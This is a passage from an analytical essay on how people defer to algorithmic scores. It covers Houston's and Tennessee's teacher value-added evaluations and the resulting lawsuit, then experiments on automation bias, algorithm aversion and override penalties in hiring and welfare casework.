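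Houston began using its new appraisal system in 2011–12, and for the first few years student performance carried the most weight, at 50% of a teacher's appraisal. In October 2012 the district added "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data" to its reasons for not renewing a contract. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins report that it had already given similar reasons in spring 2011, when it declined to renew 221 contracts and some of the letters cited poor student progress or low value-added scores. A union officer said there were more than 100 such letters. The district did not respond to the researchers' request for the figure.

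Also in 2012, the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by the value-added score. The school board monitored progress. According to the US District Court, the district evaluated principals and other administrators on whether it met the goal. Of the teachers rated ineffective, 20.3% left in the 2011–12 school year, 24.4% in 2012–13 and 25.0% in 2013–14.

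If a low score counts as advice to dismiss, Houston's target was for principals to follow that advice 85% of the time. The district never came close, and even in the last of those years three-quarters of the low-scoring teachers stayed. Either principals were resisting on a large scale or the target put less pressure on them than its wording suggests. The pressure may have been weak because the target applied to the district as a whole. Houston had about 300 schools, so a principal who kept two low-scoring teachers would hardly change the district's figure. The exit rates also don't measure obedience very well, because some low-scoring teachers would have retired or moved away anyway, and the court gave no exit rate for teachers with good scores for comparison.

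The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone for a low score alone, but the court read the record differently. Zeph Capo, the union's president, had identified 12 members who lost their continuing contracts over low scores between 2012 and 2014. These contracts have no end date, and the district could end them only for good cause. All 12 members resigned, retired or accepted another post without going through termination proceedings. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers whom it had proposed to remove over performance and lack of student progress. Such departures leave little record of what the principal thought of the teacher, because nobody has to defend the decision at a hearing.

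### Did principals change their ratings to match?

The principal's rating of a teacher's lessons was supposed to be a separate part of the appraisal. The teachers who sued alleged that Houston had a policy of requiring supervisors to bring those ratings into line with the value-added scores, which the district denied. Judge Stephen Smith found a "genuine issue of material fact" on the point, which means a reasonable jury could have believed the teachers. He did not find that the policy existed, and no trial decided the question.

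In 2014–15 the district gave student performance a weight of 30% in the appraisal and the principal's rating of instruction 50%. If principals had copied the score into their ratings, the score would have determined 80% of the appraisal rather than its official 30%.

Teachers believed that principals were adjusting their ratings. In interviews that Collins conducted for a separate study, a social studies teacher said that no principal wants a superintendent to ask why teachers with negative growth have high evaluations. An eighth-grade teacher thought a few principals would "go to bat" for their staff, but that most would write an evaluation to fit the data because they did not want to explain themselves "again and again". Another described a principal who had gone to the district superintendent to argue for keeping teachers whose data looked bad. On these accounts, principals worked under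 a comply-or-explain rule in practice, whatever the written policy was, because they could depart from the score if they were willing to keep justifying it.

These are teachers' reports of what principals did and why, and a teacher with a poor evaluation has a reason to prefer this explanation. In the same research, 55% of a sample of Houston teachers said their value-added reports did not match their supervisors' ratings, so any matching was far from complete.

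Amrein-Beardsley also examined the records of four teachers whose contracts the district did not renew in 2011. The teachers' lawyer had retained her as an expert witness, so she was not a neutral party. Teacher D's record fits the teachers' suspicion. Her value-added scores were between −2.4 and −3.9 in 2009–10, and the next year her supervisor's rating of her fell from 61.6% of the available points to 43.5%. Teacher A's rating also fell, from 89.0% to 53.7%, but her record fits the suspicion badly. Her most recent scores were +3.46 in mathematics and +1.81 in reading, so they can't have caused the drop. Her colleagues had made her Teacher of the Year in 2010, and a new principal had just arrived at her school, which was under pressure to improve its results.

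### What the judge decided

The Houston Federation of Teachers and nine individual teachers asked the court to stop the district from using the scores to end contracts. They did not seek damages. The district asked Judge Smith to throw out the whole case, but in May 2017 he dismissed all but one claim.

The surviving claim concerned procedural due process, the constitutional requirement that a government follow a fair procedure before taking someone's property. Most of the teachers had a property interest in their jobs because they had contracts with a public body. (Employees of private companies must rely on other laws.) Under the precedents that bound Smith, a district must tell a teacher why it wants to dismiss her in enough detail for her to show any error. Houston's teachers could not show errors in their scores because, as the district conceded, they could not reproduce them. Rothstein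 had also failed to reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the computer code than any teacher would get.

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine samples. Someone had destroyed the samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and the appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers' position was in one respect stronger, because there is no agreed way to measure effective teaching, as there is to detect a drug. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public employer's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy while keeping the algorithm secret.

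The district replied that the score was only one factor, which the officer at a dismissal hearing might or might not consider. Smith answered that, given the exit goal and the new ground for non-renewal, it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would or could freely disregard the number the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. He gave more weight to what the district had made clear it wanted than to the officer's formal freedom.

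Smith may have overstated this slightly. In the one hearing that Amrein-Beardsley and Collins followed to its end, the officer did question the score. Teacher C had taught remedial sixth-grade classes with students as old as 15, and the officer noted that her students had probably biased her results and that she lacked several years of consistent data. But she lost her contract in 2011, before the district adopted the exit goal that Smith relied on.

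The teachers won on their right to check the scores, but their other claims failed. They argued that the scores bore no rational relation to good teaching, but that test is easy for governments to meet, and the Constitution allows them to use "blunt tools". Smith also rejected the argument that the system was too vague. The teachers' complaint that principals had stopped judging for themselves and matched their ratings to the scores came under equal protection, the guarantee against arbitrary differences in treatment. It failed because Smith could not see how the practice sorted teachers into classes at all.

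The two sides settled in October 2017. Houston agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher's contract as long as the teacher could not verify the score. By then it had let its contract with SAS lapse.

### Tennessee looks for the gap

Tennessee also used a SAS score. It introduced its evaluation system in 2011–12, after winning about $500 million in a federal competition for school reform. For teachers of tested subjects, lesson observations by principals and other evaluators counted for 50% of the evaluation, growth in students' scores for 35% and another measure of achievement for 15%. Observations and growth were each scored from 1 to 5.

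In *Tennessee Teacher-Observation Scores Inflated*, Sawchuk (2012) reported in Education Week that 16% of teachers got a 1 for growth in the first year, but only 0.2% got a 1 from their observers. Kevin Huffman, the state's education commissioner, thought principals found it hard to be frank in small communities. "You sit the next pew up from me at church," he said, speaking as one of their teachers might. His department proposed that evaluators whose ratings deviated significantly from the value-added scores should repeat a four-day certification course. An official of the Tennessee Education Association, the teachers' union, suggested that the value-added scores might be wrong instead. When the Tennessee Department of Education (2012) announced its recommendations, it mentioned fair implementation across districts but not retraining.

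For 2013–14, Tennessee made the evaluators' exam harder and hired more coaches, according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *State Makes Improvements to Teacher Evaluation System after Second Year of Implementation* (2013). The department's *Teacher and Administrator Evaluation in Tennessee* (2015) reports the results for that year.

| 2013–14 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
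|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.3% | 2.8% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| Growth | 19.7% | 9.6% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 35.0% |

Observers put 3.1% of teachers in the bottom two levels, while the growth scores put 29.3% there. This gap can't show which measure is wrong, because the two use different standards. A growth score compares a teacher with an average, so some teachers will fall below it however good the teaching is across the state. An observer compares a lesson with a written description of good practice, which every teacher could in principle meet.

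The department chose schools for coaching, not individual evaluators. It counted a teacher's observation and growth scores as misaligned if they were three or more levels apart, such as a 4 from the principal and a 1 for growth. It then picked schools with a high percentage of such teachers, but did not say how high. In 2013–14 it found 58 schools in 33 districts. Seven coaches observed and rated lessons with the evaluators, watched them give feedback and showed them how to run the conversations with teachers. In its summary the department called the people they coached "struggling evaluators".

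The share of teachers with misaligned scores depends heavily on how large a gap counts as misalignment. The next edition, the Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher and Administrator Evaluation in Tennessee* (2016), lowered the threshold to two levels and reported that 93% of teachers with the lowest growth score had a misaligned observation score. Its table of 24,031 teachers by both measures implies that 16% had scores at least three levels apart and 37% at least two. In 99% of the cases with a gap of at least three levels, the observation score was the higher one. A rule against large gaps was therefore, in effect, an instruction to principals to give some teachers lower observation scores.

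In its *Teacher and Administrator Evaluation Policy 5.201* (2017), the Tennessee State Board of Education called a gap of three or more levels "outside the acceptable range". The 10% of schools with the highest share of teachers with such gaps had to accept more training. A district where the share was 20% or more could lose its freedom to use alternative evaluation methods the following year. The board also required each principal's own evaluation to include a review of how well they evaluated teachers. The board didn't say there that reviewers should count gaps, but a principal whose school had just appeared on the state's list might reasonably have expected them to.

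A teacher who disagreed with her score could file a grievance only over whether the data were hers and whether the evaluator had followed the procedure, not over whether the score misjudged her teaching.

The pressure Tennessee's principals felt is harder to gauge. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins cite reporting from 2012, before the coaching started, that supervisors there had begun to adjust their ratings to match the scores.

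### Was agreement a sign of accuracy?

The state had a respectable case. Before 2011, Tennessee evaluated its experienced teachers about twice in ten years and generally gave them the top rating, which helped nobody improve. Under the new system, average observation scores rose steadily with growth scores, so principals could evidently tell stronger teachers from weaker ones, but they were reluctant to use the bottom of the scale. Of the 5,152 teachers with the lowest growth score in 2014–15, observers gave only 25 the lowest rating. Huffman argued that a struggling teacher whose boss tells her she is fine will not change what she does. Even Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, severe critics of value-added scores, accept that observation ratings are probably inflated.

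The Tennessee Department of Education said that a strong relationship between the two measures gives more confidence that a teacher's feedback is accurate. It called them pieces of a larger puzzle and never claimed that they should match perfectly. The department is right as a general principle, since a story is more likely to be true if two witnesses tell it without having spoken to each other.

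A principal's rating is a useful check on the score only if she reaches it independently. Suppose the score is wrongly low for 10 in every 100 competent teachers, and a principal who judges for herself also wrongly rates 10 in 100 as weak. If those mistakes are unrelated, only 1 competent teacher in 100 will get two low marks, and an employer that requires both before dismissing anyone will rarely dismiss the wrong person. If the principal adjusts her rating to fit the score, all 10 will get two low marks, and her rating will no longer catch the score's errors. Worse, anyone who reviews those teachers' files will be more confident in the result than if she had given no rating, because an experienced principal's judgment seems to confirm the statistical model's.

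Houston's teachers made this objection when they complained that alignment subverted the independence of the principal's rating. The objection doesn't defeat the state's case, because a principal who gives everyone a 4 is independent but no use as a check. A state needs her ratings to be honest and to track the quality of the lessons, and it can test whether they do by comparing them with something other than the score. For example, a second trained observer could rate the same lesson without seeing the score or the principal's rating.

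Tennessee's education department judged coaches primarily by whether the gap between principals' ratings and teachers' growth scores shrank. The coaches watched lessons alongside evaluators, so a gap could have served as a reason to visit. A coach might have found that a principal's 4 was too generous, or that it was fair and the growth score was misleading. But a coach who sided with the principal would have left the gap unchanged, and the visit would have counted as a failure.

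The coaching did very well by that measure. Misalignment fell in about 49 of the 58 schools, in 45 of them by more than ten percentage points, and ten schools went from double figures to zero. In an earlier group of schools that had coaches in 2012–13, the share of teachers with an observation score of 4 or 5 fell from 72.0% to 56.8% over two years, while the share with a growth score of 4 or 5 rose from 26.4% to 33.3%. The department took this as a sign that coaching improves teaching as well as ratings.

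Coaching may explain some of the narrowing. But the state picked these schools because their gaps were unusually large, and part of any unusually large gap is bad luck in that year's test results. Such gaps narrow on average the next year, with or without a coach. The department did not report what happened in similar schools that had no coach. It said that coached evaluators showed "better accuracy" than the rest of the state, but this claim is nearly circular if accuracy means closeness to the growth scores, which is how the department measured the coaches' success.

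A principal could also have closed the gap without getting better at judging lessons. On a scale of 1 to 5, a principal who rates every teacher a 3 can never be three levels away from the score. The department seems to have noticed a problem like this, because in 2016 it planned to extend coaching to "non-differentiating observers", who give most of their teachers similar ratings. It also planned to send coaches to schools whose staff had a negative view of teacher evaluation.

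### What became of the policies

The Tennessee State Board of Education's *Teacher and Administrator Evaluation Policy 5.201* (2020) still had the three-level rule for individual teachers. The board's *Educator Evaluation Policy 5.201* (2022) has a much gentler test instead. The state now compares the average of all the ratings an observer gives with the average growth score of the same teachers. The observer's results may count as out of range only if the two averages differ by three or more. The tenth of schools where this is most marked "may" have to attend training, which used to be mandatory. The board's *Educator Evaluation Policy 5.201* (2025) has the same wording.

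Almost no observer can fail this test. Under the state's main evaluation model, the average observation score in 2024 was 4.07, according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher Evaluation Report* (2026). An observer with that average would be out of range only if her teachers' growth scores averaged 1.07 or less, meaning almost all of them had the lowest possible score. A principal can now score several weak teachers very generously without the state's formula flagging her, if the rest of her staff do reasonably well.

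The growth score still counts for 35% of the evaluation of a teacher in a tested subject, while the weight of observations has fallen from 50% to 40%. A district may also let a teacher with a growth score of 4 or 5 use that score as her entire evaluation if that raises her result, so a good score can replace the principal's judgment.

The share of teachers who thought the process was fair to them rose from 47% in 2012 to 86% in 2025. Researchers at Vanderbilt University looked back over ten years and found that student achievement had improved more than they would have expected without the reform, and that schools had become more selective about which teachers they kept. This is evidence for the reform as a whole, which also brought yearly observations and regular feedback, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pressing evaluators to agree with a score.

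Elsewhere, the number of states that require measures of student progress in teacher evaluations has steadily declined, and Texas lists student growth only as one possible source of evidence. In Tennessee, observation scores and growth scores remain loosely related, with a correlation of about 0.3, so either one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. Observation scores have risen since 2012 while growth scores have mostly drifted down, and the gap Huffman complained about more than a decade ago remains.

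## Why do people defer to a machine's advice about another person?

Principals in Houston and Tennessee had superiors who wanted their judgments to agree with a score. But people also defer to software when nobody will question them for disagreeing. Deference means following a recommendation because the software gave it, regardless of one's own evidence. It differs from reasonable trust. A manager should probably accept a model's prediction if she knows it has predicted resignations much better than she has and she has nothing to add about the employee.

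Automation bias leads people to act on a system's incorrect advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The manager at the insurance company could make both mistakes on one screen. She could accept the 10% raise for the analyst who is leaving anyway, and fail to notice that his underpaid colleague might leave too, because the colleague's name has no label beside it. The override log could show only the first mistake, since the software proposed nothing about the colleague.

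### Checking is work

To check a recommendation, a manager has to open a file, think back over a year's work and perhaps talk to someone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. People were less likely to correct the system's mistakes if a correction took extra effort, or if they already liked AI. A comply-or-explain rule adds effort to rejecting advice, so it probably increases deference even if no one reads the explanations.

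Effort also seems less worthwhile when the advice is usually right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a model of this, which can be simplified as follows. A correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter and a wrong one is worth nothing. The advice is right with probability *a*. She can also check the candidate herself at a cost of *C*, and checking always reveals the right answer. She will check only if

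1 − *C* > *a*.

Suppose *C* is 0.2, so checking is worth 0.8 to her. If the advice is right 75% of the time, following it is worth 0.75, so she checks and is always right. If the advice is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she follows it without checking and is wrong in 15% of cases. The better software has led to worse decisions. Her choice is still sensible from her own point of view, because she saves the effort of checking while her employer and the candidates bear the mistakes.

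The result depends on how much checking helps. If the recruiter were right only 80% of the time after checking, everyone would be better off with her following the advice, which is right 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua argues that the tension between good advice and human effort would remain in a more realistic model, but it matters only where people can add something the software lacks.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so he could check the recruiters' decisions against the results. He randomly assigned recruiters to get either no advice or advice of one of three levels of quality. He told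 those who got advice how accurate it was, and paid recruiters a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and he analysed the other 32. The figures below adjust for differences between the recruiters.

| Advice | Followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
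| About 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker advice spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better advice, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not click on significantly more sections of the applications, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about what they had already opened.

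The evidence that better advice made decisions worse is much weaker. The gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored each decision on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiter's confidence, and on that scale recruiters given the less accurate advice did better, but the difference was only borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also notes that the better software was described more favourably in the instructions, so the recruiters may have reacted to the description and not to the accuracy figure.

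Later research gives some support to the finding about attention. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, cited by Dunham (2026) in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, people who reported more confidence in AI tools also reported engaging less critically with the output. This correlation doesn't establish that better tools lead to worse work, and that part of Dell'Acqua's argument still needs a convincing test.

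### Advice that seems to have no author

When a colleague calls someone unreliable, a manager can ask what happened and whether the two of them get on, but she can't question a score in the same way. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, writes that people may follow computer recommendations to minimise their own responsibility, and also because the recommendations may have "an air of rationality or infallibility". The software's design can add to this impression. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), a study of recruiting software, observes that the dashboards' lack of transparency often seems deliberate.

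The appeal of a machine's advice is probably stronger when the decision concerns another person. A manager choosing whom to promote may well worry about favouritism, which isn't a concern when she chooses a printer. A score seems to offer an outside view, even when it is built on earlier managers' ratings.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would pass on a machine's prejudice. The researchers recruited American adults online, few of whom had much hiring experience, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers matched the other four for quality. Participants normally chose three of those four, which meant picking two from one group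 and one from the other.

Everyone did the first round without advice. In later rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations that favoured neither group, leaned towards one about as strongly as real language models had in the researchers' tests, or always favoured one. For well-paid jobs the results were:

| Advice shown | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants favouring white candidates |
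|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Leaning towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Leaning towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups equally without biased advice, but reproduced whatever bias the researchers put into the advice they received. This included bias that contradicted common American stereotypes, so participants were not just using the advice to excuse their own prejudices. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them. When the advice always favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without advice.

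The matched résumés make the results look more alarming in one way than they should. No single participant who followed the machine's suggestion made a bad choice, because the two candidates were equally good. Harm arises only when many people use the same biased tool to break ties. An employer could then promote almost nobody from one group, even if each manager made a defensible choice between similar candidates. We can't tell from the experiment how many participants would have chosen a clearly weaker candidate because the software recommended him.

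### The first number on the page

Anchoring is the tendency for a number that someone sees first to pull their own estimate towards it. The pull can be measured if the person writes down a figure before seeing the advice:

weight given to the advice = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (advice − first figure)

Suppose the insurance manager planned to give her analyst a 2% raise, but she sees the software's proposed 10% and settles on 4%. The weight is (4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.25, so she has moved a quarter of the way to the software's figure. The company's log records her decision as an override, although the advice doubled his raise. If she had not thought of a figure before opening the form, nobody could calculate the weight, and she might believe that 4% was her own idea.

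Anchoring might explain why the sceptics in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed advice they thought was poor. But every participant who got advice saw it alongside the résumés, so the experiment can't distinguish anchoring from tie-breaking or saving effort. A proper test would show the same recommendation to some people before they had formed a view and to others afterwards.

### Hurry and lack of practice

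A manager with nine pay reviews due on Friday can't give each one much attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who work with AI agents, found that they checked less when they were short of time or thought the stakes were low. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one participant said. Some had decided to check less, while others noticed they were doing so only after something went wrong, such as the participant whose AI tool had cited an article that did not exist.

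A manager can reasonably ration her time if she saves it for the hard cases, but she won't always recognize them. The analyst's flight-risk label looks like any other, so she will remember that he is moving abroad only if she stops to think about him. She may also misjudge the stakes, because a raise of a few per cent is a small part of her budget but matters a lot to the person who doesn't get it.

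Wilson and colleagues chose their four-minute limit to imitate the pace of real résumé screening. They gave everyone the same limit, so their experiment can't show how much of the deference was due to time pressure. The evidence that time pressure causes deference comes mainly from people's own accounts of their work.

Over months or years, deference could also weaken the judgment managers need to spot bad advice. Dirk Lindebaum, a management professor at the University of Bath, and his co-authors call this "epistemic deskilling". He told Dunham that AI can capture only knowledge someone has codified, while managers also depend on tacit knowledge, built up by dealing with people and problems themselves. He expects the loss to be worst under time pressure, when a manager asks a chatbot for a solution instead of talking to the people involved. He also thinks managers who know they will have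 to answer for a decision may become better at judging.

Deferring to software about who will resign could give a manager more reason to defer later. A manager who has to guess who will leave is sometimes wrong, and she learns from an unexpected resignation what she missed. If she accepts the software's predictions, she makes no guess of her own, so she learns much less from a surprise. After five years she has less experience to judge the next recommendation by, and deferring to it makes more sense than it used to. Someone promoted after the software arrived may never have had practice making these predictions.

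*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying task without it. For example, a manager could write down whom she expects to leave before she looks at the flight-risk list. This takes little effort, but the evidence that managers lose skill by relying on AI is still weak. Lindebaum's argument is mainly theoretical, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for only about an hour, which is far too short to lose a skill.

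### Professionals who ignored good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A manager who sees the software fail to predict one resignation may stop following its advice, even if she has failed to predict several herself.

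The largest experiment on HR professionals found much more aversion to algorithmic advice than deference to it (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that tested whether they would repay money. They trained models to predict these results from personal details. Then 1,411 HR and banking professionals, acting as employers or lenders, each chose one person from each of 12 pairs. The researchers paid the HR professionals according to how many sums a person they had hired got right.

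About a third of the professionals decided without a model's advice. The others saw grades and recommendations from either a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality, or a "fair" model, which did not. The researchers told them which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, but they earned no more than colleagues who had no advice. The professionals mostly ignored the advice, whether or not the AI was fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the research centre, stressed in its summary that people were just as likely to follow the advice in either case, which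 is true but wrongly suggests blind obedience.

The generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' own checks, at 91% against 85%. The professionals did not follow it more often, so there is no sign here that better software made them less careful and more likely to defer. This tests Dell'Acqua's theory only indirectly, because the researchers described the models by their fairness, not their accuracy.

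The advice still influenced decisions. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those advised by the fair model favoured neither sex, and those advised by the generic model, which strongly favoured men, favoured men too. So a group can override much of the software's advice and still make decisions biased in the same direction.

### Following advice that fits

Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's prior view and rejecting advice that doesn't. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, whom Gaudeul and colleagues cite, found this among street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. This pattern is worrying in a manager because the software then makes her existing beliefs look objective and never changes her mind.

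Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with either model as with no AI, which suggests a simpler explanation. Someone who prefers German applicants will choose Germans anyway, and will appear to follow the software whenever it recommends one. If the professionals had used their preferences to decide which advice to follow, those preferences should have affected their choices more when they had advice than when they had none.

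In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, resistance to AI depended mostly on the task. They were happy to let AI analyse data, less willing to let it guide decisions and least willing to let it assess an applicant's unspoken qualities. They thought they could judge individual circumstances better than the software. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right, which makes it hard to learn when to trust either.

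### What tips people one way or the other

Participants in the American experiment followed the most one-sided advice about 90% of the time, while the European professionals hardly followed theirs. The studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but some of the differences may help explain the gap. Wilson and colleagues' participants were paid a fixed fee, had four minutes, and saw evenly matched candidates. The European professionals had a financial stake in the result, and their applicants differed in ways they cared about. They had also just stated what they looked for in an applicant, so they had a view of their own before they received any advice.

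People therefore seem most likely to defer when they have no strong view, little time and nothing to gain from being right. They seem more likely to resist the advice when they have already committed themselves, have seen the software fail or think the task needs a human being. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly, which is one reason to let the insurance manager offer 4%.

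How much people defer to a machine also depends on how they expect others to judge them for it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on AI when they knew that an HR manager would evaluate them. They had reason to be careful, because when workers played the evaluator, 70 of them showed a statistically clear reaction to other people's reliance on AI, and 69 of those gave lower ratings for it. In a company that admires independent judgment, a manager may reject good advice to look competent.

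The evidence on experience is mixed. In Dell'Acqua's study, more experienced recruiters did better than novices with the weaker advice and worse with the perfect advice, because they kept trusting their own judgment. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, hiring experience made no detectable difference, but few participants had much of it.

Participants in all three experiments chose between strangers, and comparable experiments on pay, promotion or dismissal are hard to find. A manager who has worked with someone for three years has more knowledge to weigh against a recommendation than any of these participants had. The American results may be a better guide to how a director would respond to a redundancy list for a department she has just taken over.

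### Caseworkers who rarely said no

Field evidence comes from Poland's job centres, where caseworkers used a scoring system from 2014 until the government scrapped it in 2019. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the software used 24 pieces of information about an unemployed person to assign one of three profiles. People in the second profile could get the widest range of help, and those in the third got very little. Caseworkers could accept the result without justification, but had to justify changing it.

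Caseworkers seldom changed the profiles the computer produced, though the published override rates differ. AlgorithmWatch gives an early figure of just under 1%, while Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, put the rate below 4%. The rate may have risen after the first months.

Many of the caseworkers did not trust the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. AlgorithmWatch reports that caseworkers mostly lacked the time to consider each decision, and also feared repercussions from supervisors. *How context matters* (2025), which draws on the Polish case, argues that research on deference has concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their working conditions. The Polish case supports this, since a caseworker can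 think a score is useless and still accept it because other people are waiting to be seen.

The low override rate also hides some independent decisions. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes caseworkers who treated the computer's answer as final, others who used it as one part of a wider diagnosis, and others who adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker wanted. They could adjust it without a formal override, because an interview question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, each worth a certain number of points. A caseworker who wanted someone to get a training course could choose an answer that led to the second profile and then accept the computer's recommendation. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that caseworkers sometimes influenced the results through the data they entered. The system counted these cases as agreement, although the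 caseworker had chosen the profile before the computer assigned it.

A caseworker's agreement with the computer also would not have shown that a profile suited the person, because the formula was partly designed to meet economic aims. An internal ministry report says that its designers wanted about 60% of unemployed people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, partly for economic reasons.

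### Why a high adherence rate proves little

A manager and software that both judge well will often agree, even if the manager does not defer to the software. Suppose each makes the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so we would expect an adherence rate of 82% even if the manager never saw the recommendations. If both rely on the same performance ratings, they will tend to make the same mistakes and agree even more often.

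The same adherence rate can also describe very different managers. Suppose two managers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound.

| Manager | Sound advice followed | Unsound advice followed | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers each case | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80% |
| Accepts four in five without reading them | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% |

To tell them apart, the company would have to know which recommendations were unsound, and it often won't find out for months, if ever. It could learn something sooner by seeing what managers decide without the advice. Wilson and colleagues could attribute the jump from 49% to 90% to the recommendations because they had seen the same people choose without any. An employer could make a similar comparison by running a randomized trial, as IBM could have done on attrition, or by asking each manager for her own figure before showing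 her the software's.

Even then, a manager who shifts her decision towards the advice may have learned something from it. The clearest sign of deference is that she shifts just as far when the advice is wrong, and she had the evidence to know it, as when it is right. Nobody could tell from the insurer's log whether the analyst's manager did this, because the log doesn't record the raise she had in mind before she saw the 10%.

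## What does a manager do when overriding carries a penalty?

A manager can check a recommendation, conclude that it is probably wrong, and follow it anyway because overriding it might harm her more than going along with a mistake. She has checked the recommendation, so this isn't automation bias. She is weighing two risks to herself, and simple arithmetic shows how sure she must be that the recommendation is wrong before she will override it.

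### How sure she has to be

Let *p* be the probability the manager assigns to the advice being wrong. She loses *f* if she follows bad advice and *o* if she overrides good advice. Justifying an override takes effort worth *k*, whether or not she turns out to be right. All three are losses to her personally, such as a bad appraisal or an evening spent writing, and they may differ greatly from the company's losses.

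If she follows the advice, she expects to lose *p* × *f*. If she overrides it, she expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *o* + *k*. She therefore overrides only if

*p* > (*o* + *k*) ÷ (*o* + *f*).

If both mistakes carry a penalty of 1 and she need not justify herself, the threshold is 0.5, and she does whatever she thinks is more likely to be right. Suppose her director asks about overrides that turn out badly but never about acceptances that do. If this raises *o* to 4, the threshold becomes 0.8. If HR then requires a form for each override, and filling it in adds a penalty of 0.5, the threshold becomes 0.9.

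A manager who is 85% sure that a recommendation is a mistake will now carry it out. If she is right as often as she expects, accepting 100 such recommendations will lead to about 85 bad decisions, while overriding them would have led to about 15. The log will show 100 acceptances but not her doubts, so the company won't learn that its software fails in cases like these.

The effort of justifying an override can be enough on its own to make a manager comply. Once *k* is as large as *f*, the threshold reaches 1 whatever *o* is, so she complies even when she is certain the advice is wrong. The insurance manager is nearly certain that her analyst will leave with or without the raise. But the company pays the $8,000, and nobody is likely to criticise her for following the advice, so her *f* may be close to zero. Having to fill in a short form to override the advice could be enough to make her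 approve a raise she believes is pointless, unless her conscience, or her sympathy for the underpaid trainer at the next desk, raises *f*.

Her superiors also decide what counts as a mistake. If she declines the raise and the analyst resigns in June, as she predicted, a director who sees only that she overrode the advice and the analyst resigned may conclude that she was wrong. She then has to consider how her superiors are likely to judge her decision, as well as whether it is likely to be right.

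### When a mistake against the advice hurts more

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a more general model of the same idea. A person has recommendation-dependent preferences if she minds a mistake more when she made it against the advice. Fear of an audit or a public backlash could cause this. So could loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, if people measure losses relative to the recommendation. A manager's threshold could therefore rise even in a company that never penalises anyone.

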